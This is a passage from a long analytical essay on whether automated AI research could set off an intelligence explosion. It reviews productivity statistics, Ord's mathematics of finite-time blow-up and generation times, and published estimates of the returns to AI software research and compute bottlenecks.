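US productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter alone, but single quarters are volatile. Productivity growth has therefore improved on the slump in Nordhaus's data and is back near its post-war average, but it is far from approaching 20%.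 Output per hour is also a looser measure than multifactor productivity, since it can rise just because firms install more equipment.

Pay still fails the test. Hourly compensation rose only 0.7% over the year after consumer price inflation.

Capital's share of income has moved in the direction a singularity requires. Labour received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted all other income as capital's, which puts capital's share at 47.3%. At the rates he estimated for the period after 2000, that share would reach 80% between about 2096 and 2104, so eleven more years of data have hardly changed his projected date. A rising share doesn't have to come from automation, and Nordhaus warned that housing and mismeasurement might explain much of the earlier increase.

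AI investment is the indicator that has changed most. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of US GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. This spending on building AI systems and other technology rises with investors' expectations, whether or not the systems later pay off. Even a few years of very high investment change the result of Nordhaus's test only gradually, because he measured information capital as a share of everything the country has built, including houses and factories.

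### Why AI research could accelerate first

Nordhaus insisted that progress in one field counts towards growth only in proportion to its economic value. This is a sensible way to measure growth, but it makes the statistics a poor early warning of an intelligence explosion, which would start in a very small part of the economy. If AI research made up 0.5% of output and doubled its productivity in a year, it would add only half a percentage point to that year's growth, even if statisticians captured the whole gain. Ordinary revisions can be more than half that size. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, and raised that to 2.4% a few weeks later.

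Statisticians would probably miss much of the gain in research productivity, because they value research that a company does for itself largely at cost. A laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget adds little to measured output until it sells something better. Nordhaus's tests also compare trends over decades, so an explosion that took only months could be over before the next data point.

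The opposite possibility is that AI research accelerates but the economy doesn't follow for a long time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They reject two common positions. The first, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them.

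Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug must then go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Deployment is also difficult. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

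Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss recursive self-improvement, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a “growing chasm” between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The test covered agents from mid-2026, and the group plans to repeat it as models improve. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan said that his view of AI as a normal technology holds unless some discontinuity occurs, possibly through recursive self-improvement. He argued that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

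Their argument is strongest where institutions control access, as in medicine, and weaker for AI research itself. A laboratory can adopt its own tools as soon as they work, without getting a regulator's approval or persuading customers. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies while national productivity grew at 2% or 3% a year, so ordinary productivity figures in 2026 are consistent with both their view and the expectation of an explosion soon.

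The main disagreement is over whether very capable AI would also loosen the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat them as permanent, and ask whether computer simulation could replace part of drug testing. If AI shortened the path from a promising molecule to an approved drug from many years to one or two, that would count against their view that institutions set the pace. The change would probably be visible long before economic growth reached 20%.

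## Ord's 2026 analysis of growth towards infinity

An acceleration inside AI laboratories could be well under way before it showed up in national statistics, so some researchers study the feedback loop directly. In August 2026 Ord examined which loops could reach infinity by a definite date. Under the usual growth equation, dA/dt = kAᵖ, A does so whenever p is above 1. Ord shows that this rule holds only if feedback follows a power law and every improvement takes effect instantly. Otherwise, growth can be faster than any exponential and still be finite on every date.

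### The blow-up condition

Ord replaces kAᵖ with a general function f(A) that is always positive. When A grows at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA / f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at t* if the integral is finite, and never does otherwise. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For a hyperbola that starts at 1 and initially grows 10% a year, f(A) is 0.1A² and the integral is exactly ten years. For an exponential with the same start, f(A) is 0.1A, so the integral grows like the logarithm of A, which has no limit.

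Some functions lie between these cases. With f(A) = A log A, feedback is stronger than proportional, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which also grows without limit, though extremely slowly. A therefore grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had already found such a case in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), where he solved dx/dt = x(1 + log x). If x starts at 1 and initially grows 10% a year, it reaches 5.6 after ten years, 595 after twenty and 194 million after thirty. An ordinary exponential reaches only 20 after thirty years. Moravec also found that squaring the term in brackets restores the singularity.

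Ord thinks A log A could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others' discoveries spread. He notes that Kurzweil preferred the same formula in 2003 because it avoids infinity. But only a narrow range of functions gives this result, and Ord concedes that growth could easily fall outside that range if ideas get harder to find.

Power laws with exponents above 1 can also arise naturally. In Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers. Total computing power therefore grows as the square of knowledge, and if the computers produce the knowledge, knowledge reaches infinity on a definite date. If knowledge raises only one of the two, growth is exponential. On this evidence alone, A log A would be a minor exception. Ord's stronger argument concerns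 the time each improvement takes.

### Growth in discrete steps

Ord compares AI development to the feedback that occurs when a microphone is too close to its own speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel back. These steps are short enough for a continuous equation to describe well. A laboratory that designs a model, trains it and then uses it to design the next one also improves in steps, but each may take months.

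Let Aₙ be the level after n trips round the loop. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If every trip takes the same time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A therefore can't reach infinity, however fast f grows. With f(A) = A², which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The inputs in Roodman's example of reinvested output follow the same sequence, so with one round of reinvestment a year they would grow very fast but never become infinite.

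To reach infinity, the trips have to get shorter. Ord calls the duration of the nth trip, Tₙ, its generation time, and writes ΔAₙ for the improvement on that trip. For loops that keep improving, his theorem is:

A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

In words, the generation times must add up to a finite period, and the improvements together must exceed every limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. Larger improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

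He illustrates this with two extreme loops. In one, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2ᴬ. There is no singularity because these times have no finite sum. In the other, the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth trip adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity because its generation times sum to about 100.6.

The example also shows that whether a model has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows at any level people would care about. If both loops start at 1 and time is measured in years, the loop without a singularity passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. The loop with a singularity reaches only about 500 after a century, then becomes infinite seven months later. Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on behaviour at infinity, which a real process may never approach.

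### Solomonoff's model and a minimum generation time

Ord's main example of shrinking generation times comes from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of inductive inference. Ord's simplified version uses the same series as Chalmers's speed explosion: computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months and so on, and reaches infinity at year 4. The generation times still have a finite sum if, instead of speed doubling each time, the nth generation of machines runs n² times as fast as the first, but not if it runs only n times as fast.

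Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a continuous model that included spending. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. A larger community makes computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers:

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Ord set a at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years. R is yearly spending, scaled so that R = 1 buys machines equal to the whole human community at the initial prices. At R = 1, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

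Solomonoff expected the hardware for 10,000 machines of human ability to cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would put the infinity point around 2036, if someone had written the software. He didn't take this literally, noting that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He wrote that "though infinity is a bit high", the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This is a much better forecast than the infinite one because it gives a finite quantity and a period, although "very likely" leaves the probability vague.

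A minimum generation time changes the simplified example. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because training a model or making a chip takes at least that long.

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | no finite value | 512 |
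| 6 | no finite value | 8,192 |

With the minimum, there are five doublings by year 4. After that, speed grows 16-fold every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The two versions are identical for the first three and three-quarter years, so distinguishing them during that time would require knowing how far engineers can shorten each step, not just data on speed. A minimum of one month would eventually allow 4,096-fold growth a year, so growth that never reaches infinity isn't necessarily manageable.

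For this reason Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. He warns against using doubling times instead. If yearly generations improve a system 2-fold, then 4-fold, then 16-fold, the doubling time falls from twelve months to six to three, but the generation time is still a year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, also notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next. Growth rates can also rise forever without a capability reaching infinity, as they would if it grew 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on.

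### Systems that improve while in use

The discrete model suits a laboratory that trains each new system from scratch, but it may not suit a deployed system that its developers keep improving. Ord considers a continuous version in which A's growth depends on its level some fixed time earlier, say three months. Growth over the next three months then depends only on levels A has already reached, which are finite, so A still can't become infinite.

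The result changes if the delay varies and has no minimum. The mathematician Yu Ichida studied equations of this kind without reference to AI. In *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026), the growth rate is a weighted sum of all past levels, raised to a power, and the weights fade exponentially with age. If the power is above 1, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time, however slowly the weights fade. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) extends this to growth that also depends on the present level. With exponent m on the present level and q on the weighted past, the quantity reaches infinity in finite time if and only if m + q exceeds 1, which is the same threshold as with no delay.

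With power-law feedback above the threshold, growth can't reach infinity if there is a fixed delay of one day, but it can if the delay averages ten years and some of the effect arrives almost at once. Ord's conclusion therefore requires a strict minimum delay on every route by which AI improves itself.

The deployed systems that come closest to continuous improvement are still updated in steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, adjusts the model and tests the new version for unexpected faults. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. For Tab, a model that suggests code, Cursor has reported that releasing a version and collecting the data for the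 next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

These loops are short, but they lack the feedback that an explosion requires. Jackson and colleagues report modest gains for Composer, with the share of its edits that users kept rising by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages falling by 3.13%. Better edits don't automatically make the next cycle faster, because users still have to react to them. They usually do so within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow to several hours or more as agents take on longer tasks, so greater ability could lengthen this loop.

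Developers can also improve a model without new training by writing better instructions for it, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. The research organisation Forethought compared such improvements with ones that require retraining in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In one of its simulations, software efficiency reached infinity after about five months when every improvement took effect immediately. With retraining, it took 16 months if the initial training run lasted 100 days, and ten months if it lasted 30 days.

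In the simulation, retraining slowed the acceleration but didn't stop it, because developers can use a gain in training efficiency to shorten the next run instead of making the model smarter. This is a good argument against the claim that today's training times prevent acceleration. But it doesn't answer Ord's objection, because software efficiency reaches infinity in the simulation as a result of training time shrinking without limit.

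Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important loop can keep getting shorter indefinitely. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and redesigning its scaffold (the software that gives it instructions and tools) can take seconds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* similarly gives software the shortest delays and chip factories the longest. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because they change only a small part of the system, as when a model rewrites its scaffold but leaves itself unchanged.

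This is a judgement about engineering, which the theorem can't establish. A loop lasting hours or less would be evidence against it if the gains continued through many rounds and also shortened the rounds. Cursor's systems have loops that short, but their gains don't shorten the rounds.

### What A should measure

Most recent models, including the version of Jones's model that Ord uses, avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by letting A stand for computational efficiency. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also become more intelligent.

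Anyone who measures intelligence directly has to choose a scale. In chess, Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line as computers improved. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The same progress is exponential when measured by strength, so whether AI is accelerating can depend on which of two reasonable scales someone chooses.

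Whether growth reaches infinity depends less on this choice. If A goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. Chalmers conceded that a logarithmic rescaling might defeat his argument, but it can't remove a vertical asymptote.

Other scales can reach infinity. Suppose a system makes 0.10 errors an hour and its developers cut that rate by 0.02 every year. The average time between errors rises from 10 hours to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and then 50, and becomes infinite after five years. This curve is a hyperbola, even though the error rate falls at a constant pace. Physicists call an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure a "coordinate singularity", and Ord applies the term to cases like this.

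Ord thinks the same problem affects the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. An AI with an infinite time horizon would no longer fail at the kinds of computer task in METR's test, however long they were, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. METR also can't measure very long horizons, because its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours.

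An infinite time horizon could thus be a real event without being a singularity in any important sense. Ord adds that increasing how long AI can work is unlikely to shorten the feedback loop much, since the loop depends on how quickly AI can work. Even with infinite computational efficiency, AI might remain weak in areas where no program can check its answers, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

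### Very fast growth without a singularity

In a path Ord considers plausible, progress starts at the exponential pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, so for a while progress is faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Progress finally flattens as AI nears a ceiling, which could come from hardware, algorithms, training data or the limits of intelligence.

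The fast exponential phase depends on each trip round the loop improving AI by about the same percentage, an assumption Ord finds plausible but doesn't test. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, growth would be slower still.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software efficiency could rise between a millionfold and ten quadrillionfold after AI fully automates AI research, before reaching a ceiling. At the pace of the example with a three-month minimum, growth would reach such a ceiling between about year 8 and year 16. Year 4, when the singularity would otherwise have occurred, would pass without any special event, though the growth rate would stop rising at roughly that time.

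AI progress could be dangerous without accelerating continuously. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability.

Ord's analysis also implies that measuring the strength of feedback over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless researchers assume a particular formula, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level of A up to infinity. Under the power-law formula, a measured elasticity above 1 implies a singularity. Without that formula, Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also check whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and how much further generation times can shrink.

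## Estimates of whether AI software progress can sustain itself

If AI companies stopped adding chips and researchers, their models could still improve through software, which includes algorithms, training data, training methods and scaffolds. Whether this progress would speed up or fade depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and estimates for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

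### How the threshold arises

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Jones's 1995 research equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

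Now suppose, as Ord does, that AI does all the research. Labour is then computing power times software efficiency, or L = CA, with C fixed. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling time of six months.

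| | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Second doubling (months) | 9.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Third doubling (months) | 15.1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Fifth doubling (months) | 38.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Total time for ten doublings | 86 years | 5 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

With r at 1.9, the doubling times add up to 21 months, after which the equation makes A infinite. In reality, the doubling times would stop shrinking before then, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do and because, as Ord argues, generation times can't shrink forever. The table also shows that an r slightly above 1 does not compress years of progress into months. At 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes about three years instead of five.

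Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an example in which one AI researcher writes a paper a month and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing with each doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates whenever a doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers.

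### Evidence from the US economy and chess

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research, because the same ratio describes human research. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the best-known estimates of this kind in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They found that fields such as computer hardware and agriculture needed ever more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. For the US economy as a whole, they put r at about 0.32. A simpler calculation, dividing the 1.41% annual growth in multifactor productivity from 1948 to 2014 by the 5.15% annual growth in research input, gives 0.27. If AI software followed the same pattern, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the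 last.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the same US data and got 0.25. They also found that productivity and research input rose so closely together that 67 years of figures are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not statistically rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that this measure of research has no effect on productivity. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can still trust the ratio, but the data alone barely support that belief.

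The same group then studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its Elo rating into software efficiency, counting a gain of about 99 points as one doubling. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold.

The result also depends on whose work counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base. A faster-growing input gives a lower r. Bloom's group had abandoned several case studies over this problem, including one on lighting, which became cheaper through better generators as well as better bulbs. They didn't know how to add up the relevant research.

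### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI had measured the fall in computing power needed to recognise images equally well. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch, "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used publication records to estimate r in three areas of AI. Their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

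| Field | Central r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | | Bloom's group |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Epoch |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

The range for chess is a 95% interval, and the others are 90% intervals. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, Ho and Whitfill's interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Language models are the most relevant field and the only one whose entire interval is above 1.

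Even there, Ho and Whitfill consider the underlying measures weak. Counting publications about language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models rely on, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff and computing power of AI companies misses academic research. For output, they had only an average rate of progress for language models, so they had to assume the rate was constant. Including slower-growing academic research would probably raise r, but other corrections could lower it.

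In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would reach ten times its original pace within about a year and a half.

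This timing depends on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists assume that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which would put λ below 1. If λ is 0.6, a value Davidson has used, and r stays the same, progress still accelerates, because that depends on r, but the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

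Eth and Davidson raised their estimates because measures of training efficiency miss improvements made after the main training run and most gains in what AI can do. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2, because past software progress came while computing power was also growing, and a fixed supply of chips would allow fewer new experiments. The final range includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold above which software progress would accelerate without more computing power.

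Forethought also shows that a fizzle could be fast at first. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in less than a year, even as progress slowed.

### How much progress could fit into a year

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would happen after AI fully automated AI research. In their simulation, 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, while the supply of chips stays constant. Their results, published by Forethought, give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. The chances of fitting the same amounts of progress into four months are about 40% and 10%.

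Davidson and Houlden drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They reached the median by adjusting Epoch's computer vision result step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
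| Researchers can't look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are educated guesses. The first adjustment, for example, doubles r on the basis of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other steps would give an r of about 0.6, and progress in the median simulation would slow down instead of accelerating.

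The headline probabilities depend less on r than they seem to. Davidson and Houlden assumed that half of recent AI progress came from software, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Their median assumption is that automation initially makes it improve eight times as fast. With their median values for r and λ, each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. The 60% figure therefore reflects mainly the assumed initial speed-up. They based that assumption partly on a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for overall progress ranged from a twofold to a 20-fold speed-up. Sustained acceleration matters more for the ten-year result, which also requires software to be far from its limits.

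Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. The model leaves out pauses people might impose to check for safety.

### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of AI systems doing research grew but the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, most of them might end up waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, the same kind of measure Nordhaus used for the whole economy.

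Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments, and the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If it is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, because only the labour part of the research input grows. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power makes up about two-thirds of that input, which would cut r to a third of its value. Even their figure for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6. If the elasticity is below 1, experiments hold back progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have produced one without AI.

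Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies bought so much more computing per employee that the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that experiments must grow with the best models to show what works at that scale. They replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, so the same data now suggested that companies could not replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers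 add nothing without extra experiments.

Neither result is reliable. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their model it makes an explosion implausible.

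Eth and Davidson had already offered several replies to the computing objection:

- More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
- Researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.
- AI researchers could catch more bugs, choose better experiments and stop them as soon as the answer was clear.
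- Work on prompts and scaffolds needs few large experiments.

The first reply fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better algorithms also let a company train a more powerful model on the same chips, and an experiment at that new scale takes as much compute as before. The second reply is stronger, but a fixed ability to extrapolate isn't enough. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number doesn't grow over time. AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. The last two replies are plausible, though nobody has measured how large such savings could be.

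Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Companies could also check how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. Only organisations with a lot of computing power could do this at the scale of the best models.

### Efficiency and capability

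The equation for r treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of an ordinary one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

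In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. He calculates a separate return for each, and both must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but research still has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with a fixed supply of computing power, which leaves less for each task.

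Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at leading AI companies had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of its growth to software. He estimated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. These estimates give a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

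Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower return in 80% of the draws. Better data on how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs together.

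In one of his four sources, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model to see where the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023 had come from. They accounted for a gain of about 6,900-fold, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more in larger training runs. If only that remainder would continue on a fixed stock of chips, the return on efficiency would be about 0.1. This is an extreme case, since researchers might still find better methods for hardware of the present size, but it is a good reason to doubt any estimate of r from a period when computing power was growing rapidly.

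Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold them back. Such a shortage would make an explosion less likely than his results suggest. The model also never reaches full automation, and it counts AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficiency gain. Superhuman judgement could make an explosion more likely than his results suggest.

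### A reproduction number and linked loops

The feedback could also become self-amplifying before AI replaces all human researchers. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a test modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. His version compares two effects of a small improvement in AI's research ability:

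reproduction number = boost to later research that reaches the next system ÷ rate at which further progress gets harder

The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the value is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a closely related threshold. In their model, shortages of human labour, experiments or data can weaken the feedback.

In Burtsev's basic model, rapid progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. A laboratory that buys more chips or hires more people progresses faster, but its reproduction number stays the same. A laboratory just above the threshold, meanwhile, may at first seem to be making ordinary progress. As in Ord's analysis, the length of the development cycle also limits the acceleration. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and a new system takes six months to develop, the effect of a small improvement can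 grow by at most 20% per cycle, or 44% a year, however many researchers work on it. The reproduction number eventually falls below 1 again as ideas run out.

The model also applies to several laboratories that learn from one another. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and ideas from the other add 0.4, neither could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because the combined number is 1.1. Data from a single company therefore might not show an acceleration of the whole industry. Burtsev has not estimated the number for any real laboratory, and his simulations use illustrative values.

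Research on chips could add another feedback loop, which would also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though they say the estimate may be too high. By that estimate, research yields much higher returns in hardware than in software, but new chips take years to manufacture and install.

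In a 2026 paper on linked feedback loops, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled hardware and software research together. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automating both fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They add that no data exist on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow research.

### What Chan and colleagues make of the evidence

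In September 2026, Chan and his co-authors called the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed", but concluded that it was consistent with a software-driven intelligence explosion. The co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the assessment isn't independent of the estimates it covers.

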